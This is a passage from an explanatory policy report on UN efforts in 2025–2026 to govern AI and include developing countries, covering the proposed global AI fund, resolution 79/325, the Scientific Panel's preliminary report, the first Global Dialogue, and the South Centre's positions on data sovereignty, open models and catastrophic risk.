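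He also repeats the Centre's August 2024 request that countries remain able to regulate data flows, but goes further than the Centre by naming data localization as one way to do so.

Much of the article describes what developing countries are already doing. India has committed $1.25 billion to AI projects, including computing infrastructure, and Brazil has a $4.07 billion investment plan. Danish wants countries to share such experience. That would help with policy design and training, but a country without Brazil's budget would still need outside funding for hardware.

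### The global fund on AI

In July 2025 Guterres delivered the financing report that the Compact had requested, the United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025). He sorted countries into five tiers, from those just starting with AI to those that develop it, and proposed a fund with an initial target of $1 billion to $3 billion. According to Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General report outlines voluntary financing options for AI capacity building*, the money would help a group of countries move up from the lowest tier within two to four years, and some would move up another tier. A steering committee of donors, UN bodies and beneficiaries would guide the spending.

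Governments and philanthropies would provide most of the core funding. Guterres also suggested that large technology platforms contribute 0.01 to 0.05 percent of the value of certain transactions. Raising $3 billion at those rates would require $6 trillion to $30 trillion in transactions. Cryptocurrency exchanges could contribute too, and development banks could co-finance projects.

All of this funding is voluntary, so it is not guaranteed to come on top of existing aid, as Correa and colleagues had asked in 2023. The proposal would also tie payments to results. Donors like this, but it could be hard on governments in the lowest tier, which have the fewest people to design projects and document outcomes.

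Guterres repeated the call in February 2026 at India's AI Impact Summit, according to UN News' *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund to ensure AI benefits* (2026). By then the target was $3 billion, which he described in a speech published on the United Nations website as less than one percent of a single technology company's annual revenue. It is also roughly a thousandth of the ITU's estimate of the cost of connecting everyone to the internet. Divided equally among the 118 countries in the Advisory Body's count, it would be about $25 million each, which could pay for training and a modest computing centre but would be far too little for a competitive AI industry.

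It is unclear how much has been pledged to the fund, or whether it was operating by late 2026. The United Nations' *Objective 5.9*, a page that tracks this part of the Compact, marks the submission of the financing report as a completed milestone, which does not show that the fund has money or is operating. The South Centre's *SC Inputs to Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), sent in April, lists the fund and resolution 78/311 among the resources that the Global Dialogue could draw on. But Guterres was still appealing for the fund two months earlier, and the resolution has no budget.

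African countries may also get money through the "AI 10 Billion Initiative", which the African Development Bank, the UN Development Programme (UNDP) and other partners launched in February 2026. In October, UNDP (2026) described a visit to the bank as a step from launching the initiative to delivering it.

### Resolution 79/325

Narayanan had written that the usefulness of the new UN bodies would depend on their structure, membership, mandate and funding. Costa Rica and Spain led the talks on these questions, and on 26 August 2025 the General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning*, without a vote.

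The Scientific Panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General recommends candidates after an open call, and the General Assembly appoints them. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff cannot serve. Candidates must disclose conflicts of interest, but the resolution does not bar people who work for AI companies. One co-chair comes from a developed country and the other from a developing country. For the other seats, the resolution calls for geographical balance without setting a quota.

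The Panel's main task is an annual report that synthesizes existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. The report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the Panel can summarize the evidence on job losses, for example, but should not tell governments which law to pass. It has no power to inspect models or demand information from companies. Military AI is outside its scope too.

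The Global Dialogue meets once a year, for up to two days, alongside an existing UN event. The Assembly scheduled it for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. Governments and other participants meet together, with a separate high-level segment for governments. The seven listed themes are:

- safe, secure and trustworthy AI
- capacity gaps, including access to high-performance computing
- social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical implications
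- compatibility between governance approaches
- human rights
- transparency, accountability and human oversight
- open-source software, open data and open models.

Market power and benefit-sharing, two of the main concerns in the South Centre's papers, are not on the list. The list is not exhaustive, and the co-chairs choose the main topics, so developing countries could still raise both issues.

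The co-chairs write a summary of each meeting. In 2027 they will also hold talks among governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities for international AI governance. These will inform the review of the Compact during the General Assembly session that opens in September 2027. The Assembly may then also decide whether the two bodies continue and on what terms.

The Advisory Body had recommended two dialogues a year, quarterly research digests, and a place for governments to share information about serious AI incidents. The resolution provides for only one dialogue a year and for thematic briefs when the Panel considers them necessary, and it contains nothing specific on incidents.

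The result was mixed for the South Centre. In August 2024 it had asked for a multilateral follow-up body with lasting funding and adequate representation of developing countries. The new bodies are inside the UN, and each is guaranteed a co-chair from a developing country. But the Secretary-General has to support them "within existing resources", and travel money for delegates from poorer countries depends on donations, which companies may also make. The resolution requires the UN to publish contributions, so the Centre could at least see whether AI developers were funding the bodies that discuss them. Governments will have their own talks only in 2027, and anything they agree there will not be binding.

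### Fragmentation and the case for a UN anchor

In November 2025, three months after the resolution, Naidu and Danish argued in Policy Brief 148 that AI governance had become too fragmented. According to the summary on the South Centre's *Digital Fragmentation* page, UN processes, trade talks and smaller groups of countries have produced overlapping agendas, which has reduced participation from the Global South. Naidu and Danish call for stronger processes anchored in the UN, for AI regulation to go together with industrial policy and control over data, and for countries to keep their policy space.

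Attending many meetings is a burden for a small delegation. Danish's SouthViews article, drawing on Guterres's 2020 roadmap, adds that developing countries have no common entry point to digital governance. A ministry with limited staff must therefore first work out which forum matters. The South Centre itself has since adopted the argument that the UN should be the anchor. Its *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) asks the UN to "continue to anchor discussions" and to make the various processes more coherent.

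One reply is that having several forums gives countries more choice. Researchers at the Bennett School of Public Policy in Cambridge (2025) studied regional AI governance and found that different methods produced equivalent safety and accountability. Asia-Pacific countries, for example, use regulatory sandboxes, which let companies test products under supervision. The lead author, Aleksei Turobov, concludes that effective governance does not need identical rules everywhere. Naidu and Danish could accept this, since policy space also means that rules will differ, and a UN anchor that produced uniform rules would reduce the freedom they want to protect. Their complaint is stronger about the number of meetings than about the variety of laws.

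Smaller forums have also helped some developing countries advance their priorities. India promoted digital public infrastructure, such as shared identity and payment systems, during its G20 presidency in 2023. Brazil and South Africa continued the work, and the idea features prominently in the Compact. But such forums are open mainly to large countries, and none of the 118 countries belongs to the G20. Other members can also block agreement. In September 2025 the United States rejected a G20 ministerial declaration on the digital economy, so South Africa could issue only a chair's declaration, according to Research ICT Africa's *A networked approach to capacity building* (2025).

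The UN has the same problem with the United States. *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (Global Times, 2026) reported that President Trump, in a speech to the Assembly in September 2026, dismissed international control of AI as a "globalist scheme" that his country would not accept. Developing countries can outvote the United States in the Assembly, an advantage they lack in forums that work by consensus, but the Assembly cannot make American companies follow the outcome.

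Resolution 79/325 added two bodies without closing or merging any, which makes it hard to see them as a cure for fragmentation. Holding the Global Dialogue alongside an existing UN event saves some travel, but delegations still have another agenda to prepare for. Other bodies have also appeared since. According to Mills, China's World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization launched in July 2026 with 29 signatory countries.

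Amandeep Singh Gill, who heads the UN's digital office, conceded in Devex's *UN tech envoy talks AI governance and the private sector* that the spread of forums may look messy. He saw the Scientific Panel and India's summit as bridges for developing countries. Narayanan and Danish (2026), in *Leading Global Artificial Intelligence Governance from Outcomes to Impact*, also want to connect the UN bodies with the AI summits and other initiatives, which is more realistic than expecting the UN to replace them. The Panel is more likely than the Dialogue to save small countries work, because a ministry can use the same assessment of the evidence in every negotiation. The Dialogue would save them work only if other forums used its conclusions instead of repeating the same discussions, but the General Assembly gave it no power to make them do so.

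A report from Fudan University in Shanghai puts less weight on who attends the meetings. Its central claim is that inclusive governance depends on giving countries AI capability, and it recommends a multilateral financing window for this purpose. It also recommends a new summit on AI capability and development. The South Centre wants both representation and capacity, and so far the UN has done more about representation.

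## The Scientific Panel and the first Global Dialogue in 2026

The General Assembly appointed the Scientific Panel's 40 members on 12 February 2026, by 117 votes to 2 with 2 abstentions. It held a vote only because the United States requested one. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026), the American delegate called the Panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and wanted the UN to concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid. Paraguay also voted against and Tunisia abstained, but the UN's account of the meeting records no reason from either. Ukraine said it abstained because the expert nominated by Russia had close links with Russian institutions and helped to manage a state-owned bank.

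Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, regretted that there had been a vote. The margin is a little less impressive because 72 of the 193 member states recorded no position. Despite American opposition, two of the Scientific Panel's 40 members are from the United States, the same number as from China, and eight are from African countries.

The Panel first met online on 3 March. It chose two co-chairs: Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize, and Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who helped develop the methods behind current AI and now works mainly on its risks.

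### Three tasks for the Panel

In April, Danish (2026), in *Engaging the UN Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence for the Global South*, proposed three tasks for the Panel, speaking only for himself:

- Measure AI's effects on developing economies, including how much value AI companies draw from these countries' data and whether the gains come from replacing workers.
- Assess who has access to AI, especially the most advanced models, and whether existing ways of sharing its benefits work.
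- Map the forums that discuss AI governance, who takes part in them, and whether they represent developing countries' priorities adequately.

Danish argues that global averages hide what governments need to know, because AI's effects depend on how fast a country adopts it and which industries the country relies on. This is a good reason to want country-level evidence, but the Panel may not be able to provide it, because the General Assembly told it to synthesize existing research. If no economist has estimated what Nigerian data is worth to a language model, the Panel can only point out the gap. He also wants the Panel to "advocate for allocating resources" so that developing countries can take part in AI forums, which is hard to reconcile with its duty not to prescribe policy. Mapping the forums is the easiest task he proposes, since the Panel could do much of it from membership and attendance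 lists.

### What the Panel reported in July

The Panel had only four months to write the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). Its figures on concentration support much of what the South Centre has said. In 2025, institutions in the United States produced 59 notable AI models, those in China 35, and those elsewhere 13. The United States had 75 percent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China had 15 percent. Private companies developed 91 percent of the notable models.

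The Panel also found that AI works badly or not at all in most of the world's 7,000 languages, although more than 1,000 of them already have the social and digital foundations for inclusion. In one study of Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and Ethiopia, machine translation turned "antibiotics" into "insecticides" in a sentence telling patients what they had received intravenously.

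| Danish's task | What the Panel reported | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Economic effects and the value of data | Employment of young Americans in exposed jobs fell by roughly 15 percent in relative terms, while studies in Denmark found almost no effect | An estimate of the value drawn from developing countries' data |
| Access and benefit-sharing | Figures on computing power, models and languages; suggestions such as computing credits and preferential access to models | A review of how well existing benefit-sharing schemes work |
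| Governance forums | A list of summits, standards bodies and networks, which the Panel considers "thematic, partial and ad hoc" | Who takes part in each forum and whose priorities it reflects |

The Panel acknowledges some of these gaps. It says economic research is biased towards rich countries, large firms and formal jobs, so policy based on it may not suit the places where two thirds of the world's workers live. It calls the distribution of AI's gains the unresolved core question, and wants more research on the AI supply chain, including how companies collect and label data.

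The Scientific Panel reports, citing UNCTAD, that 118 countries are not engaged in major AI governance discussions. This appears to be the Advisory Body's count, but the Panel does not mention that the count excluded discussions at the UN.

The Panel reported that the top AI score on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, had risen from 8 to 45 percent in 16 months. Scores that change this quickly soon go out of date, so an annual report is better suited to questions whose answers change slowly, such as who owns the computing power.

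### What the South Centre wanted from the Dialogue

The co-chairs of the Global Dialogue, El Salvador and Estonia, invited written contributions in March. The South Centre secretariat's *Inputs to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), sent in April, prioritizes four of the General Assembly's seven themes: capacity-building, AI's social and economic implications, human rights, and open-source AI. It does not prioritize the theme of "safe, secure and trustworthy AI", although it supports safe AI in general terms.

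The Centre wanted governments to remain the primary actors in regulation and to have dedicated time at the Dialogue to share their experience, while others contributed evidence. It also proposed working groups to meet between the annual sessions, with members from governments, civil society, universities and technical communities, but did not list companies. Working groups make sense because two days a year is very little time for seven themes, but they would add meetings to a calendar that the Centre already considers too crowded for small delegations.

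In May, the South Centre published, with its usual disclaimer, a policy brief by Narayanan and Danish on how the Dialogue could carry forward the results of India's AI Impact Summit. By March, 92 countries had signed the summit's declaration. The summit also produced a charter on wider access to AI resources, and AI companies voluntarily committed to share insights into how people use their models and to test the models in more languages. Narayanan and Danish want the Dialogue to build on these results with finance, technology transfer and training.

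They also want the third and later Dialogues held in the Global South, partly because visas and logistics make Geneva and New York hard to reach. That would help civil society groups in the host region. It might not help small governments, many of which already have diplomats in Geneva and New York and would have to pay to fly them elsewhere.

At the Dialogue, the South Centre made seven requests in its own name, in the South Centre's *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026):

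1. Strengthen the governance of AI training data, including by treating it as a sovereign resource, so that developing countries control its use and share in the benefits.
2. Expand financing for AI infrastructure, including through the proposed global fund.
3. Enhance capacity-building partnerships, including between developing countries.
4. Make knowledge sharing and technology transfer mandatory, together with training and technical assistance.
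5. Promote open-source AI that countries can adapt to their languages and cultures without depending on one supplier.
6. Aim for regulations that work together without being identical, so that countries keep their policy space.
7. Enable developing countries to take part substantively in setting AI standards, safety approaches and evaluation methods.

Mandatory technology transfer goes well beyond the Compact, which provides for transfer on "mutually agreed terms", and the Dialogue has no power to require it. The Centre also called for "measurable, financed, and auditable outcomes" but did not propose an indicator, an amount or a deadline.

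The request about standards and safety is more practical. The Panel reports that models produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training data than in English, and that safeguards may not fit local patterns of misuse. Its example is a scam in East Africa that uses mobile money and local languages. Testers who know those languages and payment systems are more likely to catch it.

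### Training data as a sovereign resource

The South Centre does not define the "national data" that a state would control. A state can easily control its own records. For example, a health ministry that holds a million X-rays can refuse to share them or license them to a company for a fee. Public text is much harder to assign to one country. Several countries use Swahili, and a Swahili news article might be written in London and stored on a server in Ireland, so no single government has an obvious claim to it. Companies have also copied much of the public web already, and a government cannot take those copies back. Sovereign control would therefore work mainly for unpublished data and data that has yet to be collected.

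The Centre's July request could also give a government control over data that belongs, in any ordinary sense, to its citizens. In April, the Centre objected that companies take data from countries and communities without informed consent or compensation. A patient could make the same complaint if a ministry sold their X-ray without asking. The law could require both the patient's consent and a state licence, but the request mentions only control by countries.

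The value of the data is also hard to measure. One method is to train a model with and without a dataset and compare the results, but this can undervalue datasets that overlap. Removing Kenya's Swahili text might make little difference if Tanzania's remains, and vice versa, so each would look almost worthless even though the model needs at least one.

The Shapley value, a method from game theory, deals with this by averaging what a dataset adds to every possible combination of the others. The national datasets of the South Centre's 54 members can be combined in 2<sup>54</sup> ways, or about 18 quadrillion, and an exact calculation would require training a model for each. Researchers can approximate the answer, but governments arguing over money could easily dispute the approximation.

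A levy on AI revenue would be simpler, because nobody would have to work out what a particular dataset is worth. The Panel puts the annualized revenue of leading AI companies at more than $70 billion. One percent of $70 billion is $700 million, or about ten cents a year for each person in the Global South. Governments would still have to negotiate a formula for dividing the money. Dividing it by population would send the largest shares to India and China, while dividing it by the amount of text in the training data would favour countries that publish a lot online, many of them rich.

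In June the South Centre held a webinar on earning money from Global South data through digital public infrastructure, according to its *Global South* page. One model on the agenda was called "Democratic Data Monetisation".

Sovereign control also partly conflicts with the Centre's support for open-source AI. Anyone can download and adapt an open-weight model, but the Panel calls a model "open-source" only if its developers also release some of what others need to reproduce it, such as the training data. A country that publishes its data for everyone to use can no longer charge for access or decide who uses it.

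Open-weight models fit better because a hospital can download one and adapt it to its own records without sending them abroad, and the developer cannot later withdraw the model. But this depends on someone else having built a good model. The Panel recommends public datasets for neglected languages, and there would be fewer such datasets if every country kept its text private.

A more promising idea in the Centre's April inputs is for developing countries to build publicly owned open AI systems together. Countries that share a language could pool their data, train a model and release its weights while keeping the most sensitive records at home. Each country would have to give up some control over its data, which is probably worthwhile for a small country that could not train a competitive model alone.

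### What the Dialogue produced

The Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. The hosts cited thousands of participants and some 1,600 written contributions in the opening session, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*. The Panel presented its report, and participants discussed four groups of topics: AI's opportunities and implications, the AI divide, safety and trust, and human rights and oversight.

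In the session on the AI divide, Robert Opp of UNDP distinguished between access and adoption (United Nations, 2026). Some countries lack affordable computing power and skills, but AI is also arriving through procurement and outside vendors faster than public institutions can keep up. This supports the South Centre's argument that access without the capacity to use AI is not inclusion. It also means that, for some governments, having people who can check contracts is more urgent than having a data centre.

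The formal product of the meeting is a non-binding summary by the co-chairs. According to Mila (2026), the Montreal research institute that Bengio founded, the second Dialogue is planned to take place in New York in May 2027 and to draw on the Panel's next annual report.

The first Dialogue fulfilled most of its mandate by bringing many people together around a shared body of evidence. It could not deliver the money and mandatory technology transfer that the South Centre had requested, and a co-chairs' summary falls far short of the "auditable outcomes" the Centre wanted.

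Some civil society groups were critical before the meeting began. In a joint statement, the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance, two coalitions with many members in developing countries, said that AI had "consolidated the neocolonial structures of development". CADE's *The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance* (2026) reports their claim that a handful of American and Chinese corporations controlled over 90 percent of the world's AI data centre capacity. The Panel's figures for the two countries also add up to 90 percent, but they measure where the largest known clusters are located, including public ones, not how much a few companies own. The coalitions wanted "a South-led AI paradigm" (quoted in Lean, *Southern civil society groups call for fair AI governance*, 2026).

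### The Group of 77 and the Global South Alliance

The South Centre's requests are close to those of the Group of 77. In January consultations on the Dialogue, the G77 called for adequate financing, capacity-building and technology transfer, and welcomed Guterres's report on funding options. In another statement, it warned that developing countries "must not remain mere consumers of AI technologies" and asked for technology transfer on "fair and equitable terms". The Centre goes further and demands that technology transfer be mandatory, perhaps because, unlike the G77, it does not have to negotiate wording that all the Group's members and negotiating partners will accept.

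The Global South Alliance wanted limits on AI as well as a larger share of it. Its *GSA Written submission to the UNGD April 2026* (2026) asked for agreed "red lines", meaning uses of AI too dangerous to human rights, democracy or society for anyone to accept, and for a shared understanding of how to implement moratoria on such systems. Its *GSA inputs to the UNGD* (2026) called for mandatory data protection and human rights assessments before deployment, with independent oversight.

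The South Centre did not ask for red lines or moratoria in its April inputs or its July statement. It also did not repeat Correa and colleagues' 2023 suggestion that governments consider requiring an impact assessment or approval before a new technology goes on the market. The Alliance is now closer to that position than the Centre is.

This difference matters because red lines would restrict governments too. A ban on mass facial recognition, for example, would limit the police in developing countries as well as the companies that sell them the software. An organization whose members are governments has less reason to propose such limits than a civil society coalition does. Policy space and red lines can coexist only if governments accept that some choices are outside the policy space.

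### Optimism and catastrophic risk

On 5 October, Danish published *Why is the Global South optimistic about Artificial Intelligence?* as a South Centre policy brief. He compared countries' statements from the UN's high-level week, 22 to 28 September, and concluded that governments in the Global South see AI's potential for development much more positively than those in the Global North. He contrasts this optimism with growing claims in the international community about existential risk, the risk that AI could end or permanently ruin human civilization. The abstract offers possible explanations for the difference and ways to make use of the optimism, but doesn't include the number of speeches, the method for classifying them or a tally of results.

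Speeches at the UN are also an imperfect measure of what governments believe, let alone what their citizens believe. A president who wants investment in data centres has a reason to emphasize AI's benefits. A government can also be optimistic about AI in hospitals while worrying about AI in cyberattacks. In its April inputs, the South Centre complained that global discussions focused on AI's potential benefits and minimized its downsides, and it asked for critics to be heard at the Dialogue.

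Other researchers think developing countries should pay more attention to catastrophic risks from AI. *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?* (Abungu, Malonza and Adan, 2023) considers what Global South countries can contribute to governing these risks, including the risk that highly capable AI pursues goals contrary to human values. *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* (Abungu and Iradukunda) argues that these countries have a stake in how such systems develop. A global catastrophe would also harm countries that had no part in building the technology.

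The Panel also finds that the Global South is disproportionately exposed to AI misuse because it relies on foreign software and has fewer resources to limit the damage. In 2026, advanced models found serious flaws in widely used software, including a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Developers gave only selected organizations access to these models so that the flaws could be fixed before attackers found them. A country without access has to rely on others to protect the software its banks and hospitals use, which makes access to AI partly a safety question.

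Concern about catastrophic risk extends beyond rich countries and AI companies. On 7 September, the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, warned that advanced AI could pose "an existential risk to humanity" if left unchecked (Raja 2026, *UN*, Third World Network). Researchers have also launched a Global South AI Safety Research Network. Kenya's ambassador Philip Thigo called it "timely but also late" because safety discussions had excluded developing countries (Digital Watch, *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network*).

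In early December 2026, the South Centre's *AI Governance* page listed no separate reply to the argument about catastrophic risk. Danish's brief comes closest, but it represents only his own views. The role in safety standards and testing that the Centre has requested would serve both priorities, since the same people could check whether a model gives bad medical advice in Tigrinya and whether it helps with cyberattacks.

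The Centre's and the Panel's priorities conflict over open models. The Centre favours them because they let countries avoid dependence on a single supplier. The Panel warns that nobody can recall a highly capable model once it is public, even if it turns out to be dangerous.
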